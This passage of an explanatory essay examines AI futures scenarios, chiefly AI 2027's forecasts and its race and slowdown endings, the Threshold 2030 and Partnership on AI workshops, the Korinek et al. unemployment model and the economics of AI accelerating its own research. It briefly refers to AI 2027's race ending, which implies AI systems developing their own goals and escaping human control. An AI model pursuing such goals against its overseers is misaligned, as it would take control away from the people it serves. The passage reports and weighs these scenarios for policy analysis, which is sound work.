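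The story comes with five supporting forecasts, which cover computing power, when AI surpasses human programmers, how fast progress would be after that, what goals AI systems would have, and the theft of models. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these forecasts turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. He regretted that many readers had missed them.

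The forecasts support the story less than this suggests. According to Lifland, the work on computing power and on AI's goals came early and shaped the plot. The forecasts of dates and speed came later and mostly explained reasoning already in the story, although the one on speed affected the spacing between milestones. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. The match between the story's dates and the forecasts is therefore weak evidence for either. The AI Futures Project also got independent estimates from an outside group, FutureSearch, which are a better check.

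AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores until the end of 2026. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the authors thought the pace that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year but still has an 85 percent chance of being wrong.

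Writers of a detailed story also have to choose specific events when they are unsure what would happen. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that AI develops in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. He pointed out that always choosing the most likely event makes a story too calm. Suppose that each month has a 3 percent chance of some astonishing event. In any given month, there will most likely be no such event, but the chance of three years without one is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33 percent. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few astonishing events. Adding more would have given critics more unlikely details to attack.

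The team finished the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They wrote the slowdown afterwards, partly to show what success might look like and partly because they feared that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They tried for some time to write a version in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. The institute MIRI has long warned of human extinction from AI. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a commentator there, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. The team does not recommend the slowdown as a plan.

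Both endings share every event up to October 2027. Readers can use them to compare two responses to superhuman AI, but not to compare a world in which it arrives in 2027 with one in which it doesn't. The extreme development therefore occurs in every branch, rather than in just one scenario of the set. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) varies another assumption by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, but superhuman AI still arrives.

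Readers have also disagreed about what kind of document the scenario *AI 2027* is. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, said that it could be read as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction from the culture of the AI companies, and recommended both readings. The scenario describes its story as a best guess and its goal as predictive accuracy, which puts it much closer to a forecast than the British scenarios are. This has the benefit that readers can check its dated claims against events.

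### Giving experts the technology

Arguments about what AI will do to the economy often turn into arguments about how good AI will be. The Threshold 2030 conference, held in Boston in October 2024, tried to prevent this by fixing the answer in advance. The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus gave 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters three descriptions of AI in 2030:

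1. AI systems are better versions of those of 2024 and still wait for instructions.
2. AI outperforms people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks, but is worse at combining tasks and dealing with colleagues.
3. AI outperforms people at all cognitive work and can replace almost any employee directly.

Participants set aside their own views on which description was likely. On the first day, they wrote accounts of the economy and society under each one. On the second day, five groups drew diagrams of cause and effect. The productivity group, for instance, could start with something measurable, such as the length of clinical trials, link it to the rules on testing drugs with AI, and trace the effect on output. The other groups worked on the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. The groups used their diagrams to estimate what people would observe in 2030 if the third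 description came true.

The organisers also asked participants for ordinary forecasts of what they expected to happen. In their accounts of the third scenario, unemployment went as high as 40 percent and governments paid everyone a basic income. In their forecasts for 2030, the same people expected 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians, a 2 percent increase in global unemployment and a stable labour share. The exercise gave the extreme scenario as much attention as the others, and the forecasts made clear that it was not a prediction. This is the clearest demonstration in any of these projects that experts can work seriously on an extreme scenario without expecting it.

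A drawback of this method is that nobody had to explain how AI would reach the capabilities the organisers specified, or whether there would be enough chips to run it everywhere. The participants did consider some practical limits, since they expected poor infrastructure and slow organisations to restrict the use of AI through 2030 however capable it became.

The choice of participants also matters, and those at Threshold 2030 were mainly specialists. In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with other groups, and the Windfall Trust held a workshop in Washington for 46 people. About a third came from industry, including leading AI developers, and most of the others came from trade unions and civil society. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes the workshop's two scenarios, which draw partly on work by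 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to owners of assets before tax and welfare systems can adapt. In "Slow", people get fewer hours, more contract work and less predictable pay, while the unemployment rate stays too low to cause alarm. A set of scenarios built only around the unemployment rate would miss the harms in "Slow".

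### Judging the result

A good set of scenarios has to be internally consistent. Checking pairs of outcomes is a reasonable start, but it catches contradictions only between broad claims, not between quantities. In Take-Off, for example, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment is above the level of a recession. But its account of the labour market omits the number of people displaced, so readers cannot check whether one follows from the other. In an economic model, these quantities would have to be consistent with each other.

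Consistency rules can also exclude futures that should be in the set. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume better AI will spread faster, and that the opposite is possible. As a result, none of its scenarios combines a 5 for capability with a low score for adoption. Yet Clark expects roughly that future, and the participants at Threshold 2030 also thought that AI would spread slowly even if it became very capable. This is the most serious gap in the British set, because such a future would require different policies. Officials would have time to reform unemployment insurance, but much less time to secure the AI systems.

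The second test is whether the scenarios require different things of the planner. Two futures with different growth rates but the same list of tasks are effectively one scenario. The Washington workshop did better on this test. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026), participants working on global questions tended to see retraining as most useful in "Slow", and leaned more towards public investment and social protection in "Fast". Those working on the United States wanted training in both, which makes it a candidate for starting now. Many participants also worried that none of their proposals was large enough for "Fast", which a discussion of the expected case would probably not have brought up.

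Finally, a set should not contain a middle case that readers will take for the forecast. Readers can easily make this mistake when three scenarios are arranged in order of strength. Threshold 2030 avoided it mainly by collecting real forecasts as well. The British set describes its middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends, which makes it sound like the default, but splits it into a future with stable employment and one with mass layoffs, so a reader who looks only at the middle still has to prepare for both. Partnership on AI used only a "Slow" and a "Fast" scenario. This removes the case readers would most likely take for the forecast, but it also leaves out everything between the two, and the participants still disagreed about how likely each scenario was.

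## How would AI produce mass unemployment, step by step?

The British government's Take-Off scenario includes no estimate of how many people would lose their jobs, so that figure has to come from an economic model. The working paper by Korinek and colleagues provides one for the United States. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in its extreme scenario, near the low end of the range in Amodei's warning. Anthropic's institute published the paper, and some of the model's starting values come from records of how people use Claude, the company's AI system. That is a reason for caution, but the paper lists every input, and anyone can use an online tool to change the main ones and see how the results change.

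The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of American workers, and AI can do some of their tasks. AI does none of the work of the other group, which includes electricians and cooks, until 2030. The model runs month by month, and most results are measured against a scenario without AI in which GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

### The inputs

| Input | Symbol | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
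|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI affects by 2030 | m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion: how often people use AI for those tasks by 2030 | d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Productivity gain per task by 2030 (in logarithms) | a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New human tasks per automated task | ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | μ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
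| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | θ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Wage rigidity: share of a wage gap left after a year | ξ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first input weights tasks by pay, so an hour of a lawyer's work counts for more than an hour of a receptionist's. The gain of 0.80 means a task done with AI becomes about 2.2 times as productive (e^0.8). A gain of 0.30 means about 35 percent more output for the same cost.

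All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates, with m at 0.14 and d at 0.10. The estimate of m comes mainly from data on Claude, used as a stand-in for AI in general. For diffusion, Korinek and colleagues used a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms said in late 2025 that they used AI. They set d below 0.18 because firms that use AI use it for only some of their work.

The values for 2030 are assumptions, though some have a basis in evidence. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat application already look like automation, where the user hands over a task and the AI completes it. The share is about three quarters when other companies' software calls Claude directly. An automation share of 0.9 therefore extends an existing pattern. The extreme value for new tasks is harder to defend, because it assumes that no new kinds of human work appear. In the United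 States, new kinds of human work roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and appeared at about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years.

### From cheaper tasks to a larger economy

When a task becomes cheaper, the economy gains roughly the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of total spending. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Labour receives 60 percent of national income at the start, so the gain in productivity is approximately 0.6 × m × d × a:

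Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.0072, about 0.7 percent  
Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0324, about 3.2 percent  
Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144, about 14.4 percent

The full model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The shortcut's estimate is a little high in the extreme scenario because people spend a smaller share of their money on tasks that AI has made cheap, so further savings on those tasks matter less.

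The extreme gain is twenty times the modest one, although no single input is more than three times as large. In the extreme case, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it three times as often on those tasks, and it helps 2.7 times as much each time. These differences multiply, so the result is a different kind of economy. This partly explains why published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ so much.

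GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity: 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent. The difference is mostly capital. A machine that takes over a task needs computers, buildings and electricity, so AI raises the return on capital, and investors respond by supplying more of it. In the extreme scenario the economy has 56 percent more capital than it would have had without AI. Weighted by capital's share of income, which averages about 47 percent between the start and 2030, the extra capital adds roughly 24 percent to GDP. Having fewer people in work takes away about 4.5 percent:

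1.134 (productivity) × 1.236 (capital) × 0.955 (employment) ≈ 1.34

That is close to the model's 1.324, and the same calculation almost exactly reproduces the GDP figures in the two milder scenarios.

The results therefore depend on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of using it. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that a worldwide market finances computing equipment and that companies can install it within a year or two. If the response is 1 percent instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario is only 21 percent higher, and the average wage is 9.2 percent below its no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it. If capital is available without limit, the average wage is 30 percent above that path. Scarce capital hurts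 workers because its owners can charge more for it, which absorbs gains that would otherwise have raised wages.

### From automated tasks to unemployment

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6) of the tasks people used to do, which is almost half of all cognitive work. It does 90 percent of those tasks without a worker, so people lose 27 percent of all tasks to machines, and no new tasks replace them. The net loss is just under 7 percent of tasks in the substantial scenario and 1 percent in the modest one.

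Those losses do not have to cause unemployment. A richer economy wants more meals, repairs and houses as well as more legal advice, and AI does not speed up cooking or bricklaying. The model's equations imply that, if people could change occupation freely, cognitive occupations would employ about 23 percent fewer workers in the extreme scenario and other occupations about 39 percent more. The percentages differ because the cognitive group is larger. Everyone would have a job, and the shift would resemble a very fast version of the move from farms to factories.

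Unemployment appears partly because pay for cognitive work falls too slowly. In a year, it closes only half the gap to the level at which employers would keep all their staff. While pay is above that level, employers want fewer workers. They first stop replacing those who leave, normally about 0.6 percent of cognitive workers a month, and then lay people off if that is not enough.

The other is the search for new work. Displaced people look for jobs in both groups, but an accountant is at a disadvantage when applying to be an electrician. In normal times, an hour spent searching in the other group is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent searching in one's own, which matches the share of job-finders who switch groups, one in seven. In the extreme scenario, it is only 4 percent as effective. The growing occupations recruit faster in that scenario than in the milder ones, but not nearly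 fast enough to offset this.

By 2030 cognitive employment is 21.5 percent below its mid-2026 level. Unemployment among workers from cognitive occupations is 17.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in normal times. The rate for the whole workforce is 11.9 percent, and workers from cognitive jobs account for roughly ten points of it. The published figures imply that for every 100 cognitive jobs lost, only about 37 more people work in other occupations and about 63 more are unemployed. Employment in the other occupations has grown by roughly 13 percent, but they could have used 39 percent more workers. This shortage of workers is why wages in those occupations are a third higher than they would have been without AI.

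The milder scenarios produce far less unemployment. The overall rate is 3.9 percent in the modest scenario and 4.6 percent in the substantial one, compared with a normal rate of 3.8 percent. Cognitive employment still falls by 3.9 percent in the substantial scenario, but much of that drop can come from people who would have left anyway over the three and a half years.

The ease of changing occupation is the least well supported of the important inputs, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to estimate it. Korinek and colleagues point out that unemployed managers and professionals take a job outside cognitive work only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. A value fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. The extreme scenario uses 0.04, based on a plausible but untested guess that switching becomes even harder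 when millions of people try it at once.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The speed at which cognitive wages fall determines what form the damage takes. These are the extreme scenario's results for 2030 when only wage rigidity changes:

| Wage rigidity (ξ) | Cognitive wage, against no-AI path | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully flexible) | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
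| 0.5 (standard) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.75 | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 (very rigid) | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

With fully flexible wages, cognitive employment falls by only 1.3 percent because cognitive workers accept enormous pay cuts to stay in their jobs. Hardly any of them move to occupations that are short of staff, so wages there rise by 70 percent. With very rigid wages, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work, while those who keep their jobs are slightly better off than they would have been without AI.

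Evidence on wages supports both ends of this range. Employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests a value near 0.9 for people who stay in their jobs. Pay is less rigid for people who change jobs, and displaced workers typically take losses of 10 to 20 percent when they find new work. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because the shock in their scenarios is large, visible and permanent, and because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. That is reasonable, but economists have not agreed on a value, so 11.9 percent is one point in a range from about 3 to 15 percent.

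### Why workers' total income barely changes

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. But the economy is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly the same amount (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). All the extra income goes to the owners of capital, whose earnings are 81 percent higher.

Within that stable total, cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31 percent, because their wages are 11.5 percent lower and they hold 21.5 percent fewer jobs. Workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. The transfer needed to restore the lost pay can be calculated from the model's figures. Cognitive pay starts at about 37 percent of GDP (0.6 × 0.624), so 31 percent of it is 11.6 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, or about 9 percent of the larger GDP with AI. That is roughly what the United States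 spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead after paying it. Korinek and colleagues add that transfers on this scale in response to a new technology have no precedent, and that the American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this makes the task look too hard. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he agrees with the arithmetic, which matches his own argument that a smaller share of a much larger economy can leave workers no poorer. He extended the model's scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a whole would need compensation only in the modest scenario. Automation moves the whole wage for a task to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. When the savings are small, there may be too little growth to make up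 for the lost wages.

He gives three reasons why compensating the losers would be easier than it seems. First, the workforce can adjust without retraining as accountants retire and young people choose nursing over accounting. Second, governments can tax consumption instead of wages. If workers receive 45 percent of income and account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents, so moving taxes equal to 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP. Third, governments have paid out large sums quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners cost roughly 5 percent of GDP in a single settlement.

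The point about retirement is sound, but Tabarrok concedes that it does little by 2030. The tax change would help the wrong people, because it would cut taxes for electricians whose pay has risen by a third, while an unemployed office worker, who pays no tax on wages, would face higher prices. One of the precedents was an emergency measure less than a third of the required size, and the other was a single payment, whereas 9 percent of GDP would be needed every year. His strongest argument is that the money would exist, because the extreme scenario is also a boom. This argument is weaker in the paper's variant with moderate AI and harsh assumptions about everything else, where compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the growth from AI.

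### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out ordinary recessions, financial crises, and the fall in demand that drives Citrini's spending spiral. Adding any of these would raise unemployment and lower GDP. A government or central bank would presumably respond, but the model leaves that out too.

Korinek and colleagues also do not model robotics. Better robots would raise GDP, but they would also take over the physical work that displaced office staff are supposed to move into. With wages in those occupations a third higher, employers would have a strong reason to buy robots. This omission is largely why the paper stops at 2030, so its results offer little evidence about what happens afterwards to people who have retrained as builders by then.

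A further omission is feedback from research. The economists set the gain per task by hand, and AI that improves AI cannot raise it within the model. Growth and job losses could both come faster if such feedback is strong. (The research effect that the model does contain adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030.)

Other simplifications make the results too pessimistic. New workers join the two groups in proportion to their current size, even when office hiring has collapsed, and everyone who changes group has to pass through unemployment. Historically, much of the adjustment between occupations has happened through people entering and leaving the labour force, so unemployment in the model is too high. The model also leaves out productivity growth in work that machines already did before 2024, which would raise GDP and support labour's share.

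Some of the model's omissions lead it to overstate unemployment and others to understate it, and nobody has measured whether the demand effect is larger than the effect of young people choosing different careers. The model more clearly understates the losses of individual workers, such as someone who has spent twenty years learning a trade that no longer pays, because it assumes that anyone who switches occupations immediately earns the full wage of the new one.

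*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), an Axios report on the paper, also mentions political obstacles, such as local opposition to data centres or a pause in AI development. Either would push the outcome towards the modest scenario.

### Lower and higher estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the same multiplication with much smaller numbers and estimated that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The modest scenario, the mildest that Korinek and colleagues consider, has a similar gain but reaches it sooner, by 2030. They describe its effect on GDP as only slightly larger than his, which puts it close to the low end of the estimates under debate.

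At the other end, Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) studied economies in which AI eventually does every task a person can. Growth accelerates sharply, and wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages collapse if AI can do everything, and they can fall earlier if machines replace people faster than investors add capital. The 2026 model includes a smaller version of this race, so its average wage can rise or fall depending on the supply of capital. Its extreme scenario is an early stage compared with Korinek and Suh's cases, because AI in that model can never take over more than the 62.4 percent of tasks that are cognitive, and it has taken over only 30 percent by 2030.

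The disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek is mainly about inputs. Nothing in the shared formula favours 0.7 percent over 13.4.

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult also surveyed 10,980 US adults for the Anthropic Institute. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to search for about eight months. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median results were 8.6 percent more GDP and 4.6 percent unemployment, nearly the same as in the substantial scenario.

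This is weaker support for the substantial scenario than it appears. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment, and the calculation used only the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions for 2030. The economists used the substantial scenario's own values for everything the survey did not ask about, including the creation of new tasks and the supply of capital, so some of the agreement comes from those assumptions. Respondents also gave much lower estimates when asked about their own work. Cognitive workers expected AI to be able to handle 27 percent of their working hours by 2030, whereas their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using 27 percent would put m at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario.

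About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by half or more.

### The labour market so far

American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The low unemployment rate partly reflects a smaller workforce. The labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, and economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so AI could in principle be displacing workers without raising the unemployment rate. However, that would increase the number of people outside the labour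 force who want a job, and this number fell by 547,000 in November.

AI's clearest effect on these figures is to create jobs. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs from January to October and factories added 101,000, after both had cut staff in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of this growth to data centre construction, on which spending had nearly doubled in a year. In the model, capital and manual work increase in every scenario, so the boom does not support one scenario over another.

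In his July essay, Anthropic's Peter McCrory, one of the model's five authors, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, compared with other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports McCrory's explanation that AI's abilities are uneven, and that there is no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handles every task. McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

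The best-known evidence of that comes from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations employment grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

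The details fit the model's account of how job losses begin. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has changed little, which suggests that wages may be stickier than in the model's standard setting of 0.5. If so, a large shock would produce more unemployment and smaller pay cuts than the paper's main results show.

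Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the case that higher rates caused it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the study, calls these patterns descriptive and warns that estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, is similarly cautious, concluding that AI probably has a small effect on total employment and may be part of the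 reason new graduates are struggling.

None of this can yet distinguish the modest scenario from the extreme one. The model's tasks and diffusion follow S-shaped curves that start from the same point and separate slowly. These are the shares of people's tasks that AI performs along each path, calculated from the paper's growth rates:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
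| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027 the extreme path is only one percentage point above the modest one. Almost all the difference in GDP and jobs comes after 2027, so unemployment of 4 percent in November 2026 is about equally likely in all three scenarios. Someone who gave the extreme scenario a 10 percent chance before that figure came out should still give it about 10 percent. The unemployment rate is also noisy. It fell by 0.2 points between June and November, twice the modest scenario's entire effect by 2030.

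Brown reports that workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. This does not show that the economy has already passed the substantial scenario's 56 percent, because the model starts from a conventional value of 60 percent and the two levels are not comparable. The share had also been falling for decades before anyone used a chatbot at work.

Korinek told Brown that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The scenarios should differ on these measures before they differ on unemployment. AI's share of tasks has to double about every nine or ten months until 2030 in the extreme scenario, but takes more than two years to double once in the modest one.

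## What would millions of AI researchers change?

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI's discoveries don't improve AI itself. In the other well-known extreme scenario, they do. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a company could run millions of them on chips it already owns, and their discoveries would let it run more and better ones. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Economists have since worked out the conditions for such an explosion and found that it requires more than machines that can design better machines.

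### The country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described a future AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," the scenario's best-known image, and thought it could come as early as 2026.

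In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He offers the 50 million as an illustration ("say, 50 million") and does not derive it. He adds that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, but assumes the country takes only ten actions for each one of ours. If that tenfold speed is not already counted in the 50 million, the country does the work of 500 million people.

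Amodei also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own, which would be January 2027 at the earliest. He acknowledged that powerful AI could be considerably further away.

*AI 2027* uses smaller numbers. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its best model, which together match 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times normal speed. That is the labour of 1.5 million people, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because programming was only one of the bottlenecks in its research. The fourfold speed-up is a much better measure of the effect on AI progress than the head count.

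The idea gained its most prominent supporters in September 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Korinek and others. They estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while these companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems.

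### Counting the workers

To make such a count, divide what a fleet of computers can produce by what one worker has to produce. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With invented inputs:

1,000,000,000 tokens per second ÷ 100 tokens per second per copy = 10,000,000 copies

Software can also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person who works 40, so the 10 million copies do the work of 42 million people.

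An error in either input changes the estimate proportionally. Suppose that a copy needs 1,000 tokens per second to match a good researcher, because it has to try several approaches and check each one. The fleet then supports 1 million copies, which do the work of 4.2 million people. If 10 tokens per second are enough, it supports 100 million copies. Nobody knows the right figure for a top researcher, because no AI system does that whole job yet. But even 1 million copies would be hundreds of times the research staff of any AI company, so the claim that AI workers would vastly outnumber human ones holds even if the estimate is far off.

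The claim that they would be worth as much as that many human researchers is weaker. Copies of one model have the same training, so a mistake that one makes is likely to recur in the others, whereas human scientists have had different teachers and have different hunches. Chan and colleagues point to two further problems, which also affect people: extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and some valuable research is hard to divide into parts that many can do at once. A company could reduce the second problem by running fewer, faster copies, such as 1 million at ten times the speed instead of the 10 million in the fleet above.

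### From research to progress

Economists who study innovation use an equation that relates research to new ideas. In a simple form, it is:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research, and ν is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well additional research adds up. If λ is 1, a thousand times as much research produces ideas a thousand times as fast, but if duplication lowers λ to 0.5, it produces them only about 32 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, researchers must double their effort to maintain the same growth rate when the stock of ideas doubles.

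Now let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so R doubles along with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, the returns to research:

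r = λ ÷ β, with acceleration if r > 1

The table follows from this equation with λ set to 1 and no other limits:

| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for the next doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | Time it takes, compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.3 times as much | 3.6 times as long | 87 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | the same | 6 months |
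| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times as much | 0.72 times as long | 1.6 months |

Korinek and colleagues use the value of 0.35 for research in the whole economy. They base it on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that steady progress in fields such as agriculture and computer chips has required ever more researchers. Chan and colleagues take the range of 1.2 to 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

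Taken literally, the bottom row implies infinitely many doublings in less than two years. That cannot happen, so something would have to stop the process. The equation does not show how good the software would be at that point.

### How well does anyone know r?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the research inputs that produced it. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The paper also collects published estimates of both growth rates, which makes a rough calculation possible.

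The staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the total stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. If staff account for a third of research costs and computing for the rest, research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Then:

Algorithms 2.5 times as efficient each year: r = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.8  
Algorithms 3.5 times as efficient each year: r = ln 3.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.1  
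Algorithms 10 times as efficient each year: r = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1

All three rates of improvement come from published estimates. The lowest covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while the other two cover the whole process of building a model. The range is so wide that progress could either peter out or accelerate faster than in any case in the table. The division of costs is also a guess, since AI companies do not publish it. The data are therefore too uncertain to say confidently whether r is above or below 1.

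The value of r is also decisive only if AI does all the research. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other numbers, which measure how strongly better AI raises total research effort and how strongly better algorithms raise the abilities of AI. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates without any additional people or chips. AI could therefore speed up its own development before it has replaced every researcher. It could also replace all of them without causing an explosion if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find, a case Good overlooked.

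### Why one model shows almost no effect

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030, yet the stock of ideas is only 0.61 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Their model uses the same kind of equation and even sets λ to 1, which assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

The result is small mainly because AI adds little to research. In the model, the share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed schedule, so research grows only as much as GDP does, by 32 percent. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to about 2 percent. Most of the increase in GDP comes near the end of the period, so the faster growth of ideas has little time to accumulate. Even if research stayed at the higher level permanently, the stock of ideas would grow only about 10 percent larger than it otherwise would, and this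 would take decades.

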